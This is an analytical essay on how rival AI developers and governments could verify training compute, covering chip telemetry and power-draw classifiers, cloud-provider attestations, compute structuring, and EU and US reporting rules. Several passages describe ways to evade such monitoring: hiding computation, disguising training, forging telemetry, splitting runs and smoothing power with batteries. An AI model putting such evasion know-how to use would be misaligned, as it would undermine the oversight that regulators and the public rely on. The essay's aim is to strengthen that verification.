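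From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers calculated that hidden computation could, in the worst case, reach 116% of the chips' full capacity over the period in the declared number format. (It can exceed 100% because some formats are faster.) In practice, they hid at least 41% of that capacity. Strict additional checks, including rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9%. If that limit held for all of Abilene's chips, it would still leave room for about 4.6×10^26 FLOP of hidden computation in 90 days, about 1.5 times the 3×10^26 FLOP run used as an example earlier. So an electricity bill that matches the declared work doesn't prove that nothing else ran.

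### Inside the building

An operator can read each chip's power, temperature and memory use directly, and a cloud provider may be able to do the same for chips it rents out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes early classifiers, trained on records from shared research computers, that told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, though no users were trying to disguise their workloads.

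Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could detect training that someone was trying to disguise. The classifier used nine readings that Nvidia's software reports once a second without slowing the chip. The 1,404 test runs included training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, and covered nine types of chip on machines with up to eight chips each. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises that it had not seen before.

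The classifier wrongly labeled about 3% of non-training work as training. If that rate held at a site with 100,000 chips serving customers, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them. It would flag nearly all of them during a real training run, so an auditor should look for large groups of flagged chips rather than react to single ones. A weakness that is harder to fix is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents this.

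A separate sensor can help identify a chip's workload from its power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the weights were updated, because that step makes less use of the chip's arithmetic units.

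Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training, which ran 28% to 69% slower than ordinary training. For each kind, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught each of the first three kinds at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule that looked for the dip. The auditor would need physical access to the chips, and probably someone on site all the time.

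Both of these studies trained a classifier on examples of prohibited work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on readings from an H200 that was idle or doing inference, so that it flags anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training, whether or not the training was disguised. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

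That is a good rate for one chip, but separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so this method would also need a way to combine alarms. It also depends on the recordings of permitted work. If the auditor leaves out something ordinary, constant alarms will make the mistake obvious. A more serious problem is that the detector can miss later training without any warning if the recordings include training. Kimpson used one chip and a small model with 168 million weights, so it is too early to say how the method would perform on a large run.

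### Ordinary reasons for an unclear signal

Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably the biggest gap in this evidence, because so much of the work is inference. The weight updates may run between rounds of attempts or on a separate group of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded several kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated pretraining, fine-tuning and inference. Neither study's results can be assumed to apply to RL. An auditor who relied on them might mistake a large RL effort for ordinary customer use, or its updates for a pretraining run that the company had promised to delay.

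Companies also smooth their power draw for reasons other than secrecy. Utilities limit how quickly a large customer's load may change, and Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep drawing power during the pauses in a run to meet such limits. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, keeping each chip at or above 90% of its maximum power raised energy use by 10.5%. Swings of about 20% could remain because chips briefly exceed their rated maximum. For the 60 MW of chips in an Abilene building, that would be 12 MW. Batteries in the racks can smooth the load further by charging during the pauses and discharging during the calculations.

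A flat load is therefore no reason for suspicion. With enough battery capacity, a meter at the site's entrance might show no sign of a very large run. An auditor could then measure the power supply between the battery and the chips, or the battery's charging and discharging, which would follow the changes in the run's power draw. Both options require the operator's cooperation, and if the batteries were inside the racks, the auditor would need meters there too.

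A meter on the utility's connection does not measure power generated on site. At Colossus 2, even a perfect meter there would have missed the supercomputer. The auditor needs a meter on every supply, including on-site turbines, or at least a record of the gas the turbines burn.

Training runs may be detectable even when mixed with other work. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector still found the main training run when it accounted for only 20% of the computing load. But the detector cannot determine how large a run is or whether an agreement allows it. A company that kept a promise to postpone its next large pretraining run could still set off the detector every day with smaller experiments and fine-tuning.

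## Cloud providers as witnesses to a customer's usage

A cloud provider already holds many of the records that an outside auditor would need meters to obtain. It has to know which chips a customer is using, for how long, and how they are connected in order to bill the customer and trace faults. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their chips, so other companies, including some that build competing models, hold detailed records of their computing.

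### What the records contain

*Governing Through the Cloud* sorts providers' data into five kinds, drawing on privacy policies and on conversations with large and small providers.

| Record | Do providers keep it? | Can the customer falsify it? | What it says about a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it | Who is responsible |
| Billing: chips reserved, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all | Upper limit on size |
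| Cluster data: power, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the work, which probably slows it | Which chips may be working together |
| Machine data: how busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Only by changing the work, which probably slows it | Utilization and type of work |
| Code, data and settings | No | Does not apply | Model and purpose |

A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on the size of a customer's run from billing records, which give the exact number of chips and hours. If it does not know the utilization, it can assume 100% for a strict maximum or about 40% for a realistic one. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If all the chips were H100s, 220,000 of them could perform at most 1.7×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7×10^26 at 40% utilization.

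A provider's estimate of a customer's total operations depends heavily on the peak chip speed it assumes. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. At the same utilization and the H100's rated 16-bit speed, those chips would reach about 1.6×10^26, and 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. The paper probably assumed a lower speed. Two providers could disagree by this much about identical usage, so any figure they give should include the peak speed and number format used to calculate it.

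Even so, the provider's count is far better than an outsider's, because the provider doesn't have to guess how many chips it rents out. SpaceX's first contract with Anthropic came to about $3,850 a month for each of 325,000 chips. *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by October, after several amendments, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity had arrived. At the first contract's price, that would rent about 800,000 chips. But Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together appear to hold only about 660,000, if Colossus 2 has only GB200s, and SpaceX needs some of them for its own models. The newer capacity may cost more per chip, or include chips that Epoch AI has not yet counted.

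Network records can lower the limit on how large a customer's training run could be. Chips that cannot exchange data quickly are unlikely to be working on the same ordinary pretraining run, so a provider should not just add up everything a customer rents. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Colossus 1 also contains several types of chip, and the slower ones could slow down a run.

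Traffic in and out of a site helps identify the type of work done there. Pretraining needs little contact with the internet, while traffic at a site that serves customers rises when they are more active. Anthropic counted Claude usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*), so a provider hosting Claude would expect more traffic in those hours. Chips that generate text around the clock but send little of it outside might be doing reinforcement learning, though processing a large batch of documents for the company's own staff would look similar.

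*Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that providers can probably recognize large-scale pretraining and inference from such data. They cannot learn which model a customer is training, or on what data, without seeing confidential code. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that could let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest, but this was unproven for large commercial jobs when the paper appeared in 2024.

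Colossus 1 also shows that the number of chips a customer rents reveals little about their purpose. Anthropic said it would use the site mainly to relieve limits on its customers' use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. An analyst who saw only the reservation could have mistaken it for preparation for one of the world's largest training runs. But moving customers' requests to Colossus 1 could free chips at Amazon or Google for training. Even if SpaceX truthfully stated that Anthropic trained nothing at Colossus 1, a rival would not know whether Anthropic had started a run elsewhere.

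### Record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* makes the best-known case for giving providers a formal part in AI regulation. It compares them to banks, which check who their customers are, keep records of transactions, report suspicious ones and can freeze an account. Providers would have four roles. Securers would protect models and data from theft, record keepers would keep basic records of who used how much computing, verifiers would check customers' claims against those records, and enforcers could refuse or withdraw access to chips.

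Verification would start when a customer with enough linked chips for a very large run declared what it meant to do with them. The provider would compare the declaration with its own data and ask for an explanation if the two didn't match. The paper suggests that, to protect privacy, providers might report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

That arrangement would suit a regulator better than a competitor deciding whether to match a slowdown. If a provider reports only suspicions, a competitor that hears nothing can't tell whether there was no run or nobody looked. The competitor needs an attestation, an explicit statement from someone with access to the records that the customer did or did not exceed an agreed limit.

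### Customer-identification rules in the United States

The US government came close to requiring some of these records. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owner. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a model above a set size. Critics objected that identifying all foreign customers would invade privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage while doing little against cyberattacks.

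The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule, and no final version appears to have followed. The closest binding requirement is the November 2026 export rule, under which data centers abroad that want large numbers of American chips must check who owns their customers.

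Even the 2024 proposal would have given a rival no information about Anthropic or OpenAI, because it covered only foreign customers. American developers were supposed to report their own large runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommended extending the identity checks to domestic customers who rent enough computing for the most advanced models, so that the government could compare a developer's report with its provider's records. This would affect few companies, and providers already know their largest customers. It would be harder to recognize when one customer holds accounts with several providers.

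### Adding up a customer's jobs

Compute structuring means dividing a training run between accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The name comes from finance, where people split a large payment so that the bank won't report it to the authorities. Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably catch it by pooling their records.

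The method needs each job's total operations, its speed, the bandwidth between machines, the data it exchanges with other jobs, and an identifier for the customer, which providers could share instead of a name. Software first picks out every job that might be training. It then adds up each customer's related jobs and flags the customer for inspection if their total operations or combined speed is too high.

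The conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs.
- Providers can record the necessary data without reading customers' code.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- A developer wants to finish a run within about 18 months.

The assumption about timing is safe, since the largest runs typically last about 100 days. The assumed number of providers is more doubtful. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and SpaceX are already seven, before counting any Chinese companies, although Seferis and Fist say the exact number doesn't matter. They also write that providers must already verify customers' identities, which seems to overstate US law. Providers hardly share information with each other yet, and Seferis and Fist expect the obstacles to be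 political, because governments would have to agree on a common procedure.

Seferis and Fist listed the ways they thought a developer might divide or disguise a run, and argued that the method would catch each one. They concede one exception, a future training technique whose separate parts need almost no contact with one another. Their argument is a good reason to build a prototype, but they did not run an experiment or use a provider's data, so there is no measured rate of detection or false alarms.

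False alarms could be common because the method deliberately counts doubtful jobs as possible training, and large inference jobs would exceed its compute threshold as easily as training would. The speed limit is also low, because Seferis and Fist want to catch anything that could finish a run of reportable size within three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit is about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilization. They accept the extra inspections because so few companies can afford such runs.

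A method like this could find an unknown developer that was quietly preparing a large training run, but it would add little to what we know about the leading companies. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. Anthropic would therefore trigger the alarm all year, whatever it was running.

### Who trains on whose computers

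The table shows the main arrangements that American developers or their suppliers had made public by late 2026. Most of the Anthropic entries come from The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* and the prospectus Anthropic published before its stock market listing.

| Developer | Whose computers | Announced size or terms | Does the supplier build competing models? |
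|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Up to 5 GW; at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Google, with Broadcom | 5 GW | Yes |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud capacity | Yes |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2; up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50 billion | No |
| OpenAI | Oracle, at Stargate Abilene | 824 MW of IT power in eight buildings | No |
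| OpenAI | Microsoft | Long-standing partnership | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Own data centers | Own supplier |
| Google | SpaceX | Use not stated | Yes |
| Meta | Meta | Own data centers | Own supplier |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion through 2031 | No |
| Meta | Google | Size not stated | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Own data centers; trains Grok 5 at Colossus 2 | Own supplier |

Most of these announcements concern capacity, so the table may include computers that a developer uses only for inference. Many of the amounts are also maximums or plans, and some of the equipment has yet to arrive. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), is unusually specific about use. It states that the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic.

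Suppliers' financial reports reveal little about a customer's usage. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, points out that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals, while the smaller SpaceX contract has its own entry. An analyst without access to the providers' records could easily focus most on the wrong supplier.

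### When the provider is a competitor

Four of Anthropic's five suppliers in the table also compete with it. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic too, and they and Microsoft resell its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A supplier with these interests might misuse the records it holds or misrepresent them.

SpaceX is the most awkward case because it has reasons both to hold Anthropic back and to keep it happy. In February its chief executive, Elon Musk, called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". By the third quarter a single customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg reported that this was Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Musk wrote in May that SpaceX was discussing compute deals like Anthropic's with other companies, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive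 SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026).

A provider that exploited its records could learn months before anyone else that a tenant had started a very large run. It could then time its own product launch accordingly, bargain harder over the next contract, or take the chips back. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel the agreements between them with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, in January and March 2027. If SpaceX gave notice on the first day of a run on its chips, the run would have to finish within 90 days or move. SpaceX has a strong reason not to cancel, because it would lose $3.1 billion a month, but a provider would lose nothing by quietly reading its own records.

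A provider may also protect a valuable customer. Amazon expects at least $110 billion from Anthropic over ten years and gains as an investor if Anthropic succeeds. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such ties create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Amazon could protect Anthropic without necessarily lying, by classifying an ambiguous job as inference or by not examining it closely.

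The opposite risk is that a provider uses its statement to harm a competitor that rents from it. It could report all the chips the customer rents as if they could work on one run. That figure would be accurate as an upper limit but would alarm anyone who took it as an estimate. The customer would notice and object, and it could show an auditor its own records. When a provider wrongly clears a customer, neither has any reason to complain, so that error is likely to last longer and safeguards should concentrate on it.

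### Remedies

An information barrier would separate the staff who see tenants' records from those who build the provider's own models. Large providers already control and audit their employees' access to customer data, and could extend those controls to create the barrier. It would be weaker near the top of the company, because whoever decides how many chips to rent out and how many to keep has to know roughly what the tenants use. At SpaceX, Musk oversees both businesses. A barrier also would not prevent a false attestation.

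Limiting the attestation to a yes or no would reveal less. A provider could say only whether a customer had used more than 10^27 FLOP for pretraining in the past quarter. The threshold would have to stay fixed, because a rival who could choose a new one each time would need only seven answers to place the figure in one of 128 ranges. Answers should also be infrequent, since a weekly answer that changed from no to yes would show when the run crossed the threshold.

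The threshold has to apply to pretraining alone. On the same assumptions as before, all of Anthropic's chips could perform about 3.7×10^27 FLOP in a quarter, so an answer based on its total use would nearly always be yes. The answer's reliability is therefore limited by how well the provider can tell pretraining from RL and inference, which nobody has tested publicly on a real site of this size.

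Yes-or-no answers also cannot be added up. Suppose a developer does 4×10^26 FLOP of training at each of three providers. All three would truthfully say that the developer stayed below 10^27, although the total is 1.2×10^27. An independent auditor could collect the actual figures in confidence, convert them to the same units and publish a single answer about the total, though that total may combine several separate runs. The auditor would also have to avoid counting chips twice when one provider rents them from another.

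An auditor could check for missing providers by comparing the known providers' bills with the developer's accounts. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the known providers had billed it for only $7 billion, the auditor would have about $2 billion to trace. Some of that might be an accounting difference or equipment Anthropic operates itself, but a large supplier would be hard to hide. This seems the most useful remedy because it limits what competitors learn and does not rely on a single provider's word.

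Liability for false statements would give providers a reason to take care. The penalty would have to be large, since SpaceX expects about $100 million a day from Anthropic. It would deter lies only if someone could discover them, so providers would have to keep the underlying logs and accept spot checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes both, along with a whistleblower scheme, which would be particularly helpful when a provider and its customer agreed on a false report. Penalties should apply only to deliberate or reckless falsehoods, because a provider liable for every honest mistake in classifying a job would probably refuse to give attestations.

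### Developers that own their data centers

A provider's attestation is valuable because the provider is a separate company with its own records. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, no other company invoices it, and it can move the chips to a different job without changing a contract. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that rules should treat a provider's internal use like an outside customer's. Google would then have to keep the same records, but it would still be attesting to its own usage.

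A system that relied on cloud providers would therefore expose Anthropic and OpenAI much more than Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. Google also holds records of Anthropic's computing, while Anthropic holds none of Google's. A developer that owned its data centers could demand attestations about its rivals while offering little in return. A fair agreement would have to give auditors direct access to the records of developers that own their data centers.

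Some cloud customers are also starting to take more control of their computing. Anthropic, for example, leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centers that other companies operate for it, an approach it calls "Anthropic Direct". The lessor would know how many chips there were, and the operator would know how much power they drew, but Anthropic might be the only one with a full record of the jobs run on them. An auditor could still combine the lessor's and operator's figures to set an upper limit on how much computing Anthropic could have done.

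A tenant can occasionally provide evidence about an owner. As long as Anthropic occupies all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI cannot be training Grok there. Anthropic also knows how many chips it rents at Colossus 2, so it could subtract them from Epoch's estimate of 1.1 million H100e for the whole site to put an upper limit on the computing power SpaceXAI has left there for Grok 5.

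## Training-compute reports held by governments

Cloud providers can say little about developers that own their chips, and many providers compete with their customers. A government could avoid both problems by requiring every developer to report its own training runs. The European Union does this for models above a certain size, and the United States did so for about a year. The reports are confidential, so they help a rival only if the government shares some of what it learns.

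### What developers must tell the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law.

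10^25 FLOP is now a small training run. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach it in about three days at 40% utilization, and all of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 would have needed about six hours. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That would cover fewer models but is still far below the compute the largest developers can use in a quarter.

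*Article 52*, also in the European Commission's online text, requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The duty can therefore begin before training does. *Recital 112*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, gives the reason: developers plan large runs carefully and allocate the computing in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically be certain of meeting the threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run. If so, the deadline would fall between a week before the run starts and a week after.

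That timing would be very good for checking a six-week delay, but Article 52 requires only the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and it does not mention a start date. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a notification includes the estimated compute and the method of calculation. Erben and colleagues wanted notifications to include the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilization and the basic design of the model as well. They also proposed a second report when training ends and a third when the model is final.

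Developers must separately keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, it covers the computing resources used (for example, in FLOP), training time and energy consumption. The AI Office could use these details to check a developer's total, but documentation it requests months later comes too late to give warning that a run has started.

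The Act mainly covers models that companies offer on the EU market. A developer that trained a model only for its own research could argue that it had nothing to notify. This is a serious gap, because a laboratory racing to automate its research might well not release its best model.

### What the Commission can check

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

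The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set seems to have been about the amount of compute.

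If a developer underreports its training compute, the AI Office can look for contradictions in the developer's documents. Detection is harder if the developer reports nothing. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but that works only once there is a model to test. They also suggest using cloud providers' data, though they find it unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to it. A database of large computing clusters would show which companies could have done an unreported training run, much as Epoch AI's database already does.

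Employees may be the best source, because a large run involves many people and any of them could reveal that it exists. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people working with developers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What remains of American reporting

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They had to report ongoing and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

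The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data center that had fast enough internal links and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. That speed equals about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, a cluster of this size would take about 29 days to reach the 10^26-operation reporting threshold for models, so the government would usually have heard about the hardware well before a run on it became reportable.

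In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to say whether they had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquired such a cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. Of the reporting rules considered here, this one would have given the earliest warning of a rival's run. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule.

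Some states have kept the compute threshold but not the reporting requirement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have begun training one they intend to take past that level. They must publish information about the models they release. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The law does not require any developer to report its total training compute or announce a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses compute to decide which developers it covers.

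Federal proposals have mostly moved toward risk reporting too. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. As the Institute for Progress describes them, none of these provisions covers the amount of training compute. A December 2025 order by Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission to begin work on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Presidential Executive Order on a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*. The standard could include compute, but the order does not guarantee it.

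The government also runs voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials had finished a framework for these reviews by August 1, 2026, and were about to brief companies on it, but had not said whether they would publish it. Officials may learn a lot about a finished model's capabilities from a review, but it comes too late to alert a rival at the start of training.

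### Calculating the total

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware, using the formula introduced at the start, or from the model itself. For an ordinary language model, the second method is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where *P* is the number of weights used for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces, called tokens, that the model processes during training. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight and token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights.

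Meta published enough about Llama 3 405B to try both methods. The model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, which is within the range Meta reported, this gives 4.4×10^25 FLOP, about 16% more. Restarts and other work may account for the difference. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates from every developer and treat a large discrepancy as a reason to investigate. The comparison should catch careless errors, but a developer that invented its number of chip-hours could choose one that matched.

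### What counts as training

The AI Act counts computing that a developer uses to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this rule. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model) all count toward the total, according to PPC Land.

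Reinforcement learning (RL) also belongs in the total because it changes the weights. Including it makes sense for a regulator, but it makes the total less useful to a rival whose agreement covers only pretraining. A report of 4×10^26 FLOP could describe a huge pretraining run or a smaller one followed by extensive RL. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages, and they warn that such shares are changing quickly.

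Continued training of an existing model is a bigger problem, because a rival that relied on notifications of new models would miss it. The Commission's guidelines treat the large pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle and the same developer's later training as part of that lifecycle. A developer could therefore keep improving a model it has already reported, for months and with a great deal of RL, without having to report a new one.

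A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For an original run of 3×10^26 FLOP, the limit is 10^26, or ten times the threshold for a new model. The guidelines set a simpler limit for companies that cannot find out how much compute the original run used.

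Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, can cause the opposite error. Training the small model takes relatively little compute, but its total must include the compute used for the large one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Someone who saw only the total might mistake the small model's training for an enormous new run. Synthetic data creates a similar problem. If a company uses 5×10^25 FLOP to generate one dataset and trains three models on it, all three totals may include the full amount, so adding them up could count it three times.

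Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition also gives developers a reason to find methods that fall just outside it. For mutual reassurance, separate figures for pretraining, RL and synthetic data would be more useful than a perfect definition of total training compute, because readers could then apply whatever definition the agreement used.

### What a government could pass on to rivals

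No government appears to have offered these reports as a way for laboratories to reassure one another. The table compares four ways a government could do this.

| | Public list of notified models | Yes-or-no confirmation | Published total for all developers | Disclosure to all parties at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What a rival learns** | Which models passed the threshold | Whether a named developer reported a run above an agreed size | Combined compute | Each developer's figures |
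| **Secrecy law** | The AI Act requires the list but protects trade secrets | Probably needs the developer's consent | Easiest to satisfy, if there are enough developers | Needs consent and probably an antitrust exemption |
| **If the shared information leaks** | No further harm | Little harm | Little harm | Serious commercial harm |
| **If a developer doesn't report** | Outsiders may notice a released model that is missing | The government gives false reassurance | The total is too low | Rivals may notice that the figures look wrong |
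| **If the government is biased** | It can delay or omit an entry | It can give a false answer | It can change the total unnoticed | It can alter a report or show it to one party early |

Article 52 already requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. The list would be little use for checking a slowdown, because the threshold is so low and Article 52 doesn't require entries to give the size or date of the training run. A developer would also have good grounds to call an unreleased model a trade secret, so the list is most likely to contain models that are already well known.

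A yes-or-no confirmation comes closer to what a rival needs. The AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, and the start of a very large run probably counts as one, so the developer would have to consent in advance to officials giving the answer. A developer that wanted others to match its delay would have reason to consent.

The question needs careful wording. Anthropic presumably knew before it announced its delay that its next model would need more than 10^25 FLOP, so it may have had to notify the Commission while training was still weeks away. If a rival asked whether Anthropic had notified the Commission of a new run, the truthful answer could be yes even though Anthropic was keeping its promise. The Commission would need to collect start dates and confirm that no run above the agreed size had begun. It should also wait two weeks after the period ends before answering, because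 a developer that first learned near the end of the period that its model would pass the threshold would still have time to report it.

Publishing only the developers' combined total would reveal less about each company, but it would often not show whether a particular rival had increased its training. Suppose five developers report a combined 2.0×10^27 FLOP in one quarter and 2.2×10^27 in the next, while one of them cuts its own training from 5×10^26 to 2×10^26. By subtracting its own figures, that developer can see that the other four went from 1.5×10^27 to 2.0×10^27, but it cannot tell whether all four grew a little or one of them doubled its training. With only two developers, the same subtraction would reveal the other's exact figure, so totals are better suited to checking the whole industry than to a deal between two laboratories.

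Disclosing every report at the same moment would prevent a developer from adjusting its figure after seeing the others. To guard against a dishonest intermediary, each developer could first publish a hash, a short code calculated from its report and a secret random number. After the exchange, everyone could check that the reports matched the codes, since changing even one digit of a report would produce a different code. But competitors would be giving each other detailed information about their plans, which antitrust law usually discourages. A leak would also be damaging, since the reports could help investors, chip suppliers and foreign governments.

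All four methods depend on the developers' honesty. A hash can prove that a report has not changed, but not that it was true. A government's confirmation that a developer reported no large training runs is weaker evidence than an inspector's finding that it conducted none, and officials should make that clear in their wording. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably infeasible without further laws or international agreements. Still, a false report to a government carries more legal risk than a misleading blog post, so a rival can reasonably give government reports more weight.

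Governments also favor some developers over others. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Trump has said the US cannot let China take the lead, so confirmation from the US government would probably do little to reassure a Chinese laboratory. The Commission may be more credible when one American developer wants to check on another, since both report to it and neither is European. It could not say much about a Chinese developer that offers nothing in the EU.

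### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary one-page accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

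On December 3, officials and the companies set dates for these steps. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31. The companies are also to announce by then how they will use technical controls to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

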